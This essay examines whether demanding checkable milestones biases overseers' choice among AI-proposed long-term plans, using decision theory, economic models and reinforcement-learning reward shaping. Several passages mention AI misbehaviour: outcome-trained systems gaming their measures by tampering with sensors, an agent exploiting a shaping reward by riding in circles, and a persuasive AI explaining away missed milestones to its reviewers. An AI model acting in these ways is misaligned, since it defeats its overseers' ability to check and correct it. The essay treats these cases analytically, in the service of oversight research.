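# Does requiring checkable milestones bias the choice among AI-proposed plans?

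## Why overseers ask for milestones, and what the objection is

AI systems can draw up plans that take years to carry out, such as research programmes, investment strategies and public policies. The overseer is the person, institution or trusted system that decides whether to follow a plan, by rewarding the AI for it, adopting it or letting it continue. Overseers often cannot wait for the final outcome, so they ask for milestones, which are earlier results they can use to judge the plan. A milestone helps only if it is checkable, meaning the overseer can tell with acceptable effort and expense whether the AI has reached it. Critics object that requiring milestones biases the choice toward short-sighted or incremental plans and away from better ones whose value becomes clear only late.

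### Why a ten-year plan is hard to judge

Suppose a health agency asks an AI for a ten-year research programme against Alzheimer's disease and gets two proposals. The drug-trial plan combines and adjusts existing drugs, with a trial result every year. It is an incremental plan, meaning that it improves the present situation in small steps, each visibly useful. The origins plan spends seven years working out how the disease begins, long before symptoms appear, and only then tries a treatment. It is a late-value plan, meaning that its benefit becomes visible only near or after its end.

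The obvious way to judge a plan is by its outcome, but the agency won't have one for ten years, and even then it may not show whether the agency chose well. If the programme fails, nobody will know for certain whether the plan was bad or the disease was harder than expected. If it succeeds, nobody will see what the rejected plan would have done. Not every field has this problem. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) contrasts mathematics, where checking a candidate solution takes almost no resources, with biomedicine, where each test is slow, expensive and only partly informative.

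The agency could try to judge the reasoning instead, but it may not be able to follow it. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute, describes "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", which lack clear criteria of success and on which human judgement is systematically wrong. One example is steering a body of research, which involves deciding which directions deserve resources and whether the work as a whole is broad enough. The paper is mainly about alignment research, the attempt to make AI systems do what people intend. Supervision there faces further difficulties, because nobody can safely release a dangerous system to see whether it misbehaves, and the case for trusting it may rest on concepts that humans don't have. Carlsmith (2025) similarly argues in *Can We Safely Automate Alignment Research?* that having humans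 think about the output is a rather weak way to evaluate conceptual work.

Science usually survives bad judgement because scientists can try again, whereas the health agency gets only one try per decade. Physicists, for example, believed in the luminiferous aether, a supposed medium for light waves, until Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's work in 1905 forced them to drop it.

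Watching the AI at every step is a poor alternative to milestones. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of AI agents built for long tasks, observes that long, unattended work rules out reviewing each action before it runs. Milestones are a compromise that lets the overseer check occasionally, using results they can recognise.

People seem to choose this compromise unprompted. In *Compass vs Railway Tracks*, Petridis, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 16 professionals at their own company, Google DeepMind's parent, to write instructions for a project lasting several months, once for a human colleague and once for an AI. Both versions contained milestones, but the instructions for the AI averaged 346 words, against 175 for the colleague, and several participants added compulsory stops. One told the AI to wait for approval of its search criteria before starting a literature review. Another wanted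 a daily briefing because they assumed an AI would otherwise "steamroll right ahead". Some also hoped the stops would slow the AI down enough for them to keep up. Nobody ran the projects, and the participants had the models of 2025 in mind, so the study is evidence about why people want milestones but provides little evidence about whether milestones improve the work.

### Ought's case for supervising process

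Ought, the organisation behind the AI research assistant Elicit, turned this instinct into an argument in 2022. It distinguishes outcome supervision, which trains or judges an AI by its final results, from process supervision, which does so by its individual steps. Ought's example is an AI that advises on business decisions. Under outcome supervision, developers would train it on returns and other long-run measures, so it would learn to pick actions that look good in hindsight. Under process supervision, it would learn to pick actions that look good in advance to a human who has studied them carefully with the help of AI tools.

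Ought gives two reasons for supervising an AI's process rather than its outcomes. First, outcome data are "somewhere between expensive and impossible" to collect for the tasks that matter most, such as forecasting over decades, policy and alignment research. A method that needs such data will therefore make AI good at holding people's attention and bad at long-range planning. Second, a capable system trained on an outcome measure has an incentive to game it. If the easiest way to get a high score is to tamper with the sensors or corrupt an institution, a strong enough optimiser will eventually do that.

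People do rely on process in this way. Ought points out that engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its modules and deployment plan well, although nobody had watched an identical telescope unfold in space. This example counts against the simplest version of the critics' complaint. The telescope took decades to produce its first picture, but its overseers could still follow the reasons for building it. A plan can produce its value late and still be legible, meaning that the overseer can follow its reasons and progress.

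The argument rests on a large assumption, which Ought states openly, that someone can reduce the long task to short tasks that each mean something on their own. The plan must be decomposable, meaning that an overseer can judge its parts separately and that if every part succeeds, the whole does too. A telescope comes close to this, but the origins plan may not, since every laboratory could do its part flawlessly while the guess that connects them is wrong. Bowkis and colleagues think splitting a task still helps as long as each part is easier to judge than the whole, but they regard it as an open question how often that is true in alignment research. They also warn that ten studies resting on one shared assumption are worth much less together than ten independent ones.

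Ought also concedes that, on any single measure, developers could almost always do better than process supervision by training the whole system on the final result. A reader of Ought's post on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, asked why a system would stay process-based when whoever runs it will face strong pressure to optimise it for the outcome.

### Reward, adoption, continuation

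An overseer can use a milestone at three points in the life of a plan, and it does a different job at each.

A milestone can serve as a reward during training. Developers train many agents by reinforcement learning, in which the system tries things and receives a score for how they went. When the score comes only at the end of a long task, it is hard to tell which of the many actions led to it. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of safety problems in AI agents, adds that an agent can finish a task successfully while taking needless risks along the way, which a final score won't reflect. Rewards for intermediate results give feedback earlier and more often. They also change the AI, and therefore the plans it will later propose.

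A milestone can instead be a condition for adopting a plan. The health agency might consider only programmes with a checkable result by year three. This filters the AI's proposals without changing the AI. The origins plan could be rejected before anyone has run an experiment.

The last use of milestones is to decide whether to continue a plan. The agency adopts the origins plan, reviews it in year three, and then stops it, questions it or lets it run, so the plan gets at least three years whatever the agency decides. The compulsory stops in the study by Petridis and colleagues were of this kind.

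Critics and defenders of milestones can easily end up arguing about different objections. One is that the AI will learn to chase the milestone, which concerns how the AI is rewarded. Another is that the best plan will never get funded, which concerns how plans are chosen. An agency that uses milestones only to decide whether to continue a plan has an answer to this second objection.

### Seeing progress and understanding a step in advance

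Overseers who ask for a check may also mean either of two kinds of evidence. Suppose the origins plan includes a blood test, due in year four, that predicts which healthy volunteers will show early signs of the disease by year six. The agency can verify this by counting how many predictions were right, without having a view on why the test works. If the agency instead insists on agreeing in year one that a certain protein in a certain type of cell is the right thing to study, it has to understand the biology about as well as the AI does, before there are any results to look at.

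John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, asks for the more demanding kind in the talk *Keeping Humans in the Loop*. He proposes that AI systems seek human approval before any consequential action, and that the human understand the action's rationale, drawbacks and benefits before approving it, instead of just pressing "Okay".

The sharpest form of the objection is to this demand for advance understanding. Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on "Process-Based Supervision"*, argues that training an agent only on steps its overseer approves rules out good actions taken for reasons humans can't follow. The example is move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol in 2016 and which expert commentators at first could not make sense of. Byrnes also imagines an AI that is designing an aircraft and proposes to email a bolt supplier about the temperature at which it tempers its steel. The question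 may be brilliant, but an auditor who has not worked closely on the design would have to recognise it as the one useful proposal among a thousand, or a million, that look much like it.

Byrnes does not extend this objection to every kind of visibility, and thinks that keeping each step of a project legible to the boss is annoying but probably doable. Overseers who had to approve each move in advance might well have vetoed move 37, but overseers who looked at the board some dozens of moves later would not necessarily have objected. So the objection is much stronger against advance approval than against checks on progress, and a milestone can involve either.

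### Where "legibility" comes from

The political scientist James C. Scott gave "legible" its present sense in *Seeing Like a State* (1998). Scott argues that states make a complicated reality legible by focusing on a few of its features, so that officials can measure it, calculate with it and control it from a distance. In his opening example, German foresters starting in the late eighteenth century replaced mixed old forest with even rows of one or two conifers, mainly Norway spruce, whose yield an official could read from a table. The first crop, which could take eighty years to mature, was a great commercial success. The damage to soil and growth became obvious only after the second planting, roughly a century later, and reduced production by 20 to 30 percent.

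Whether something is legible depends on who is reading it. Scott's later essay *The Trouble with the View from Above* (2010), in the online magazine Cato Unbound, compares local place names, which are precise and succinct for residents, with official names designed to guide a "stranger". A research plan may likewise be clear to a few specialists but not to the agency that pays for it.

Illegibility is not good in itself either, since what an overseer fails to see may be a danger as well as a benefit. The economist J. Bradford DeLong answered Scott in *Perhaps Sometimes* (Cato Unbound, 2010) with the example of tenants under the emperor Justinian. The emperor's poor view of the countryside did them little good, because it left them to a landlord whose hired men beat them. Illegibility is often the worry in AI safety too. In *Legible vs Illegible AI Safety Problems*, Wei Dai (2025) calls a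 safety problem illegible when company leaders and policymakers cannot readily grasp it, and warns that they are likely to release a system with such problems unsolved.

### When a preference for checkable plans is a bias

Legibility bias is a systematic preference for plans that are easy to check over plans with higher expected value. Expected value is the average of the possible results, including harms, weighted by how likely each is given what the overseer knows at the time. In the notation used here, K is that knowledge, C is the checkable plan, L is the late-value plan, and V is a plan's value. The overseer shows the bias if it regularly chooses C even though E[V(L) | K] is greater than E[V(C) | K].

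Suppose, using invented numbers, that the agency expects 150 units of benefit from the drug-trial plan. It gives the origins plan a 20 percent chance of producing a treatment worth 1,000 units and otherwise expects nothing from it, for an expected value of 200. Rejecting the origins plan because it has no early milestones then loses 50 units in expectation, and the critics are right. But suppose the agency cannot follow the AI's reasoning and sees a further 10 percent chance that the plan conceals a harm of 1,000 units, perhaps a treatment whose damage appears years later. The plan's expected value drops to 100, below the drug-trial plan's 150, so the agency is right to reject it.

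Caution about what a plan may hide is therefore not a bias by itself, and it can be well founded. As Bowkis and colleagues argue, training an AI on human approval concentrates its remaining errors among those that reviewers are least likely to catch, so a plan that is persuasive but impossible to check should be rated somewhat lower. An overseer can lower the rating too much, but a critic cannot prove this bias by pointing, ten years later, to a rejected plan that would have worked. The critic must show that the overseer had reason to expect more from that plan when it made the choice.

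There is some reason to suspect that overseers get these estimates wrong. In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, Evans (2026) reports how 6,749 scientists rated ideas that language models had derived from the scientists' own papers. The raters favoured ideas that resembled their own, and they valued a high probability of being true over novelty. Favouring probable ideas is defensible, since expected value is probability times payoff. It is harder to justify favouring familiar ideas, although people may also judge those more accurately. The study did not involve milestones, so at most it shows a leaning that a milestone rule could strengthen or correct.

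Critics also tend to confuse "short-sighted" with "incremental". A short-sighted plan gives too little weight to what happens later. An incremental plan moves in small useful steps, which can still serve very distant goals. The drug-trial plan would do this if each trial also stored blood samples for a study twenty years later. The German foresters' plan was short-sighted without being incremental, because they remade entire forests on an eighty-year cycle but left the soil out of their calculations. Evidence that milestones favour small steps therefore does not by itself show that they favour neglect of the future.

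Small steps can also have causes other than milestones. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* described an experiment in which 936 AI agents chose their own hypotheses and methods within broad themes set by humans. They tended to settle on small models and incremental variants of existing benchmarks. Only 20 percent of their studies introduced a genuinely new method, concept or problem setting, compared with 89 percent of comparable human papers. However, the experiment lasted only twelve weeks, which left little room for slow projects. An overseer that receives many incremental proposals can't conclude from them alone that its milestone rule produced them. It would have to compare what it chooses from the same proposals with and without the rule.

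## How a milestone rule changes which plan is chosen

A rule about when to stop a plan also affects which plan an overseer picks at the start, because anyone who knows the rule can work out how likely each plan is to be stopped. An agency that uses milestones only to decide whether to continue a plan can therefore still choose the wrong one. A small model with invented numbers shows how large this effect can be and what it depends on.

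### Two plans under the same rule

Each plan costs 5 units now and another 5 after a checkpoint, and it pays nothing unless the overseer makes both payments. Plan A resembles the health agency's drug-trial plan. It is certain to pay 16 and shows progress by the checkpoint with probability 0.9. Plan B resembles the origins plan. It pays 100 with probability 0.3 and otherwise nothing, and it shows progress with probability 0.2 whether or not it is going to succeed. B's chance of success is therefore 30 percent whether or not the overseer sees progress.

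An overseer who runs a plan to the end can expect 16 − 10 = 6 from A and 30 − 10 = 20 from B. Now suppose the overseer stops any plan that shows no progress at the checkpoint. The overseer has spent the first 5 in any case, and the rest of the plan goes ahead only if progress appears:

- Plan A: −5 + 0.9 × (16 − 5) = 4.9
- Plan B: −5 + 0.2 × (30 − 5) = 0

The overseer will now choose A, despite knowing from the start that B was worth more. This is legibility bias. It doesn't require short-sightedness, because a unit of benefit counts the same in this model whenever it arrives.

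A useless milestone does not reverse the ranking by itself. If B showed progress as often as A does, the rule would still waste some value, but B would be worth 17.5 and remain far ahead. B falls behind A only when its chance of showing progress is below about 0.4. This happens because the overseer judges both plans by a sign that A usually gives and B rarely gives, whether or not B will work.

Suppose the agency then finds a better milestone for B, such as the blood test that predicts who will show early signs of the disease. Progress now appears with probability 0.9 if B will succeed and 0.1 if it won't. B shows progress in 34 percent of cases, made up of 27 percent in which it later succeeds and 7 percent in which it later fails. Under the same rule, B is worth −5 + 0.27 × 100 − 0.34 × 5 = 20.3, slightly more than without a checkpoint.

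The general condition is easy to write down. Let p be a plan's chance of success, V its payoff and c the second payment. Let h be the chance of seeing progress if the plan will succeed, and f the chance if it will fail. The rule raises the plan's value when

(1 − p)(1 − f)c > p(1 − h)(V − c).

The left side is what the overseer saves by abandoning plans that would have failed, and the right side is what it loses by abandoning plans that would have succeeded. Under B, the overseer saves 3.15 and loses 2.85 with the blood test, which gives the gain of 0.3. With the uninformative milestone, the overseer saves 2.8 and loses 22.8.

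The condition is hard to meet for plans with a large payoff, because the overseer loses so much each time it abandons a plan that would have succeeded. If the blood test detected 85 percent of eventual successes instead of 90, the rule would lower B's value to about 18.9. Spending the last 5 units for a chance at 100 requires only a 5 percent chance of success, so the overseer should stop B only if the chance falls below that.

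A good milestone helps most when a plan is too risky to run without one. If B's chance of success drops to 0.08, running it to the end is worth 8 − 10 = −2, and no sensible overseer would start it. With the informative milestone, it is worth −5 + 0.072 × 100 − 0.164 × 5 = 1.38, because the overseer usually loses only the first 5 units. *Financing Entrepreneurial Experimentation*, by Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, makes the same point about startups, where learning through staged investment is especially valuable because most fail completely and a few succeed enormously. The same rule can therefore make a bold plan worthless or worth starting, depending on what the milestone reveals.

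### Why free information cannot hurt an ideal decision-maker

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that an ideal decision-maker never lowers their expected value by looking at free information before choosing. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) explains that Good was answering the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked why, if a probability based on little evidence is correct relative to that evidence, anyone should prefer one based on more. Frank Ramsey had proved a similar result in an unpublished note in the 1920s, and Janina Hosiasson published a related argument in 1931.

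The proof compares two ways of choosing. Take B with the blood test and leave aside the first payment. Continuing contributes 27 − 1.7 = 25.3 to B's expected value from the cases that show progress, and 3 − 3.3 = −0.3 from the cases that don't. Stopping contributes 0 in both. Without a checkpoint the overseer has to make the same choice in all cases, and the best it can do is continue for a total of 25. With a checkpoint it can continue after progress and stop otherwise, which gives 25.3. In general, if f(j, k) is what act j contributes through the cases with result k, then

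Σₖ maxⱼ f(j, k) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ f(j, k).

The left side describes someone who chooses after seeing the result, and the right side describes someone who chooses before seeing it. The informed chooser can't do worse than the uninformed one, because they can always pick the same act whatever the result. The informed chooser does better only if different results lead them to choose different acts.

When B's milestone is uninformative, continuing contributes 5 from the cases with progress and 20 from the cases without it. Both numbers are positive, so an ideal overseer ignores the milestone and keeps the full value of B. The rule requires the overseer to stop when there is no progress, which loses the 20.

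| Plan | Run to the end | Stop if no progress | Free to stop or continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 4.9 | 6 |
| B, uninformative milestone | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| B, informative milestone | 20 | 20.3 | 20.3 |
| B with an 8 percent chance, informative milestone | −2 | 1.38 | 1.38 |

The freedom to ignore a signal matters even to very cautious people. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (Iskandar, 2026) considers a decision-maker who is unsure which probabilities are right and ranks each option by its worst expected result under any of the plausible probabilities. Free information cannot hurt this person either, provided they may ignore it. Iskandar gives an example in which they may not. The decision-maker can abstain or take a bet that wins 1 if a visible signal matches a hidden fact and loses 1 if it doesn't. They don't know whether the two always match or never match. Always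 abstaining guarantees 0. If they must bet when they see one signal and abstain when they see the other, the worst expected result is −½, even though the signal was free.

Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, lists the other assumptions in Good's proof. The experiment must be free, and it must not change the situation or the available acts. Skyrms illustrates a violation with an Abbott and Costello film, in which Costello has to keep a match dry and lights it to check that it is. The decision-maker must also know that they will update their beliefs correctly and then choose the best act.

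These assumptions show that milestones can bias the choice against late-value plans only if at least one of four things is true: the overseer follows a fixed rule that ignores how informative the signal is, the proposer adapts to the milestone rule, several searchers affect one another, or making the plan checkable reduces its net value. An overseer who wrongly reads missing progress as bad news will behave much like one with a fixed rule.

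### Fixed rules in practice

Machine learning offers unusually good evidence on fixed rules, because researchers can let a rejected candidate finish and see what they would have lost by dropping it. This is almost never possible with ten-year plans.

In *Early-Stopping Thresholds for ES-HyperNEAT*, Claret, Gygax and colleagues (2026) tested an early-stopping rule on a method that evolves neural networks over 17 generations and fails to learn anything under most settings. From 90 complete runs they derived a rule that stops a run after generation three if its score is no higher than 0.140, where random guessing gives 0.1. They tested it on 180 new runs, including 90 that the rule had stopped and that they then resumed to the end. The rule kept 75 of the 83 successful runs, cut off the 8 that started slowly, and reduced computation by 41.6 percent. It worked well when most candidates were poor,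 but when they applied the same threshold to a stronger population that the search had already optimised, it kept only 31.1 percent of the successful runs.

The same researchers compared their rule with Hyperband, a general-purpose method that discards the weakest candidates at set stages. Their rule was more efficient and gave better results on average, but Hyperband occasionally found better top solutions. Someone looking for one exceptional plan would care more about the top solutions than the average.

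In some searches, early results are a good guide to which candidates deserve more resources. In *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness*, Gupta, Lei and colleagues (2026) ran AI systems on mathematical problems such as packing circles, using 30 sets of rules for deciding which earlier attempts to build on. Early progress correlated strongly with final performance across 12 combinations of model and problem. Stopping weak runs partway and giving their computing budget to stronger ones did better than committing to one set of rules picked at random. However, a program scored every attempt as soon as the AI made it, which favours early checks, and the origins plan has no such score.

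In this research, the closest match to a late-value plan is a candidate that starts behind and finishes ahead. *LCDB 1.1* (2025) is a database of learning curves, which show how a method improves with more data. It includes a test of successive halving, a procedure that repeatedly drops the worst performers. When the methods' curves rarely crossed, the procedure almost always picked the best or second-best method. It did significantly worse when the curves often crossed. So the critics are right that early elimination can discard late developers, but how much this matters depends on how common they are among the candidates, which a single striking example can't show.

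### Proposers and rivals who respond

So far the overseer has been able to choose between the two plans. In practice a proposer decides which plan to submit, and may care mainly about finishing it. Under the rule, A has a 90 percent chance of surviving the checkpoint, while B has a 20 percent chance with the uninformative milestone and only 34 percent with the blood test. A proposer who wants to finish would therefore submit A even when the overseer has an excellent milestone and would prefer B. The overseer then never sees B and cannot tell from its own records that it has lost anything because of the rule.

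Giving the overseer more freedom at the checkpoint doesn't solve this, because with the blood test an ideal overseer would stop B in the same 66 percent of cases. The proposer would need some reward for a well-run plan that ends early, or the overseer would need another way to learn which plans the proposer left out. *Long-Term Contracts, Short-Term Investment and Monitoring* (von Thadden, 1995) analyses firms that invest for the short term because they fear that outside investors will end a project early. In that model, investors who monitor the firm can overcome the bias, though monitoring has its own distorted incentives.

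Good's result applies to one decision-maker whose acts don't change how likely the various states of the world are. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) notes that the guarantee can fail in games, where this condition may not hold. If several agencies fund research at once, one agency's findings can change what the others try, so rules that suit each agency separately may still leave all of them searching in the same easy places.

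### The cost of making a plan checkable

The model subtracted nothing for developing the blood test. Suppose developing it would reduce a plan's value by k units. With the test and the rule, B is then worth 20.3 − k, so an overseer who insists on the rule should still prefer B to A as long as k is below 15.4. But B is worth 20 with no checkpoint, so the test adds only 0.3, and developing it is a net loss if k is above that. For the long shot with an 8 percent chance, the test is worth up to 1.38, because the overseer would not start that plan without it.

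Redesigning a plan to include a checkpoint can also lower its chance of success. If the researchers spend their best years on the blood test and B's chance of success falls from 30 to 25 percent, B is worth 16.0 under the rule, even if the test costs no money. That is 4 units less than the original plan without a checkpoint.

Whether this is a bias depends on why the overseer wants the check. If the overseer has good reason not to run B unchecked, the test is part of what B costs, just as laboratories are, and it is correct to count it. If the overseer demands the test out of habit, the demand biases the choice against B by adding an expense that A avoids because its progress is visible anyway. Something like this may happen in venture capital. Ewens, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf found that as investors spread small sums over more startups and abandoned more of them, funding shifted away from complex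 technologies, where early tests cost more and reveal less.

AI researchers have measured a related loss of accuracy in a much simpler setting, solving mathematics problems. In a prover-verifier game, one model learns to write solutions that a weaker model can check, while the weaker model also faces adversarial solutions meant to fool it. Earlier, Kirchner and colleagues found that a model trained this way solved 60 percent of grade-school problems, against 80 percent for a model trained only to be right. They called the difference a "legibility tax". In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) found a larger gap with small models, 22.3 percent against 57.0. They then trained one model only to solve problems and another to rewrite its solutions to make them easier to check. Accuracy was 56.9 percent, which almost closed the gap.

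Kim and Lee did not test whether people found the rewritten solutions easier to follow, and they acknowledge that the gap might be large partly because the ordinary prover had no room to reason before writing its proof. Even so, the result suggests that an overseer loses less by asking for a clear account of a plan than by asking the AI to consider only plans that are easy to explain. This approach is more limited for long projects, because a translator can rewrite a finished solution but can't produce evidence in year four that nobody has gathered.

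An early check can sometimes be made much more informative at almost no extra cost. AI developers often compare collections of training text on small models before training a large one. According to *DataDecide* (2025), this identifies the better of two collections about 80 percent of the time. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025) reports that with standard settings, small and large models' rankings of the collections had a correlation below 0.75. Lowering the small models' learning rate, which controls how far a model changes at each training step, raised the correlation above 0.92 without delaying the test.

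### Why a distrustful overseer may still want a fixed rule

If overseers drop fixed rules and judge each case on its merits, the best decision at the checkpoint can reward proposals they should never have accepted.

Suppose a weak plan requires two payments of 5 and is certain to return 8. The overseer should not start it, but once the first 5 is spent, paying 5 more to receive 8 is worthwhile. A proposer who benefits from finishing weak plans can count on this. *Credit and Efficiency in Centralized and Decentralized Economies* (Dewatripont and Maskin, 1995) models this problem in lending. The lender cannot tell at first which projects are poor, and entrepreneurs with poor projects lose if the lender stops them partway but gain if it lets them finish. A lender known to decide case by case therefore attracts these entrepreneurs, while a credible promise to stop poor projects deters them.

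This doesn't contradict Good's theorem, because the overseer's freedom at the checkpoint changes the proposals it receives. But the promise to stop has a drawback, which Dewatripont and Maskin show by adding a slow, very profitable project that looks just like a poor one at the checkpoint. Capable entrepreneurs who expect to be cut off choose quick, moderately profitable projects instead. Lenders who believe that slow projects are poor are then right, because capable entrepreneurs no longer propose them. This outcome is possible no matter how few poor entrepreneurs there are. If enough entrepreneurs are capable and the slow project pays enough, a better outcome is also possible, in which large lenders finance slow projects and capable entrepreneurs propose them. An overseer therefore can't justify its rule just by showing that the slow plans it sees are usually bad.

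In the two-plan example, an overseer who suspects serious hidden harm has a much better case for a fixed rule than one who worries about wasted money. Suppose capable proposers would bring B, and weak ones would bring the plan that pays 8, which looks the same as B at the checkpoint. If the overseer always continues, it gains 20 from each capable proposer and loses 2 on each weak one. If it applies the rule, capable proposers switch to A, which is worth 4.9, and weak ones propose nothing. Always continuing is therefore better if more than about 12 percent of proposers are capable. If the weak plan instead hides a harm and loses 100 in total, always continuing is better only if more than about 87 percent are capable. When there is only one proposer, such as a single AI, these percentages stand for the overseer's confidence that it is capable.

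Overseers may also distrust their own judgement at the checkpoint. Skyrms describes a prisoner who expects a captor to insert a "mindworm" that will make the prisoner believe the opposite of whatever an experiment shows. The prisoner therefore has no reason to want the experiment. A persuasive AI could have a milder effect if it could always convincingly explain a missed milestone and its reviewers could not tell good explanations from bad ones. The reviewers would then do better to decide how to respond to a missed milestone before the plan began.

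The agency could set conditions for stopping in advance and still use a different test for each plan. For example, it could agree to stop the origins plan unless the blood test reached a stated accuracy by year six, and set different conditions for the drug trials. That would leave little room for excuses while taking account of how each plan develops. But someone would have to judge at the start how much the blood test reveals about the plan's prospects. If only the AI understands the biology well enough to do that, the agency still has to trust the AI that proposed the plan.

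## When rewards for intermediate steps change what an agent learns

An overseer can choose only among the plans an AI proposes. If rewards for reaching milestones have taught the AI never to propose plans whose value comes late, even an unbiased overseer cannot choose one.

At each step in reinforcement learning, an agent observes the state of its surroundings and takes an action, which leads to a new state. Its policy is its rule for choosing actions. If the only reward comes at the end of a long task, an untrained agent that never finishes has nothing to learn from. Designers therefore often add smaller rewards along the way, a practice called reward shaping.

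### A bonus that changes the best route

Suppose an agent can take either of two routes. Route A ends in a payoff of 6 and route B in a payoff of 8. Only A passes a milestone, and the designer adds a reward of 3 for reaching it. A is now worth 9 to the agent and B is worth 8, so a perfectly trained agent takes A, and the designer gets 6 instead of 8. More training won't help, because A is the better route under the reward the designer wrote.

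A bonus below 2 would have been harmless. But the designer would have to know how much better B is than A to tell, and designers add milestones mostly when they don't know which route is best.

A bonus that the agent can collect repeatedly does more damage. Klassen's lecture *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016) describes a 1998 experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal and did not penalise it for riding away, so it rode in circles around the starting point. In Klassen's simplified version, each step has a reward of −1, a step towards the goal earns a bonus of 3, and reaching the goal earns 100. Going one step forward and one step back then earns a net reward of 1, and an agent that can repeat this forever has no reason to collect the 100.

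### Making the added rewards cancel

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a way to add intermediate rewards without changing which policy is best. The designer assigns each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential. When the agent moves from s to s′, it receives an extra

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Here γ is the discount factor, a number up to 1 by which the agent multiplies a reward for every step of delay.

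If the milestone on route A has a potential of 3, every other state has a potential of 0, and γ is 1, the agent gains 3 when it reaches the milestone and loses 3 when it moves on. Route A is then worth 6 + 3 − 3 = 6, and B is still worth 8. The gain and loss also cancel with discounting. For example, if γ is 0.9, the agent gains 2.7 when it reaches the milestone and loses 3 one step later, which is discounted to 2.7.

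The same thing happens on a path of any length. For a path through states s₀, s₁, …, s_T, the added rewards come to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

Every potential in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these terms cancel. If the potential is 0 at the end, only −Φ(s₀) is left, which is the same for every route from the same start. The original bonus of 3 changed the ranking because no later term subtracted it.

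The result also holds when actions have uncertain effects. Shaping lowers the long-run value of every action available in state s by the same amount, Φ(s), so the best action stays the best. Nearly optimal policies stay nearly optimal too. Without discounting, the theorem also requires every policy to eventually reach an end state with a potential of 0. Ng and colleagues also proved that, apart from rescaling the original reward, any other kind of change may make a worse policy look best unless the designer knows more about the environment.

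Milestones can fit this form. In one experiment Klassen describes, an agent had to collect four numbered flags in order before going to its goal. The state recorded which flags it had, and the potential rose with each one. Even a plan that has to undo an earlier subgoal loses nothing overall, because the agent gives back only the reward it received. But every successful route passed through all four flags, so the experiment could not show what happens when the best route avoids them.

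### A harmless reward can still hide the better route

The theorem is about which policy is best, but an agent may take a very long time to find that policy. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several common algorithms, adding these rewards has the same effect on learning as changing the agent's initial estimates of what its actions are worth. A misleading potential therefore has the same effect as starting with misleading estimates. Enough experience will correct them, but the agent may not get that experience if it avoids actions that look bad.

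Suppose route B takes five moves, and at each one the agent could turn off towards A's milestone instead. An agent with no preference stays on B half the time at each move, so it completes B in 1 of 32 attempts. If the potential has led it to prefer the turn-off, and it goes against that preference only 5 percent of the time, it completes B about once in 3.2 million attempts. Without shaping, the agent would have a similar problem once it had found A's payoff of 6, but the misleading potential creates the problem before the agent has found any payoff.

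A good potential does the opposite. Klassen notes that each state's potential should ideally equal the value of continuing from there in the best possible way. In the two-route example that is 8 at the start, 6 at A's milestone and 8 along B. Without discounting, the shaping reward is then −2 for the first step towards A and 0 for the first step along B, so the first step already shows that B is better. To design such a potential for the origins plan, the agency would have to know what a half-finished programme is worth, in which case it would hardly need the milestones.

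### When getting closer leads to a dead end

Researchers call an objective deceptive when following improvements in it leads away from the solution. Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley studied this with simulated robots that had to get through mazes in a fixed time. Small neural networks steered the robots, and an evolutionary algorithm repeatedly copied and varied the most successful networks. In the ordinary version, the algorithm favoured networks whose robots ended closest to the goal. The mazes had dead ends near the goal, so a robot could score well by getting stuck in one.

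Lehman and Stanley compared this with novelty search, which favours robots that end up far from where earlier robots ended, whether or not they are closer to the goal. They also tried selecting networks at random. The table shows how many runs produced a network that solved the maze.

| Maze | Selected for closeness | Selected for novelty | Selected at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
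| Hard | 3 of 40 | 39 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, with two outer walls removed | 2 of 100 | 5 of 100 | not tried |

In the medium maze, novelty search needed 18,274 trials on average and selection for closeness needed 56,334. In the hard maze, selecting for closeness worked no better than selecting at random. Novelty search also did better at evolving controllers for a two-legged walking robot. Controllers selected for novelty walked 4.04 metres on average, and those selected for distance walked 2.88, even though novelty search gave as much credit for a new way of falling over as for a step.

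This only partly supports the critics of milestones. Novelty was as easy to check as closeness to the goal, since both scores in the maze used only the robot's final position. An early, checkable result therefore helped the search find a route whose value appeared late. An overseer could likewise reward a research programme for ruling out a previously untested explanation, without asking whether this brought a treatment closer.

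The success of novelty search also depended on favourable conditions. The outer walls limited how many new places a robot could reach, and when Lehman and Stanley removed two of them, the advantage nearly disappeared. The definition of "new" mattered too. When they described each robot only by its distance from the goal, novelty search solved the hard maze in just 11 of 40 runs. Even the successful version needed about 35,000 trials on average, each of which showed immediately whether the robot had reached the goal. An AI can search this way in a simulation, but a health agency can't run 35,000 ten-year programmes. Lehman and Stanley warned against concluding that novelty is simply the better objective, and suggested using it to find rough solutions that an ordinary objective could then refine.

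### Step-by-step feedback for language models

Language models let researchers directly compare process supervision, which gives feedback on each step, with outcome supervision, which checks only the final answer. A solution to a maths problem can contain a mistake and still end with the right number. Only process supervision can catch such a mistake, which was part of the early case for it that Uesato and colleagues helped to make in 2022.

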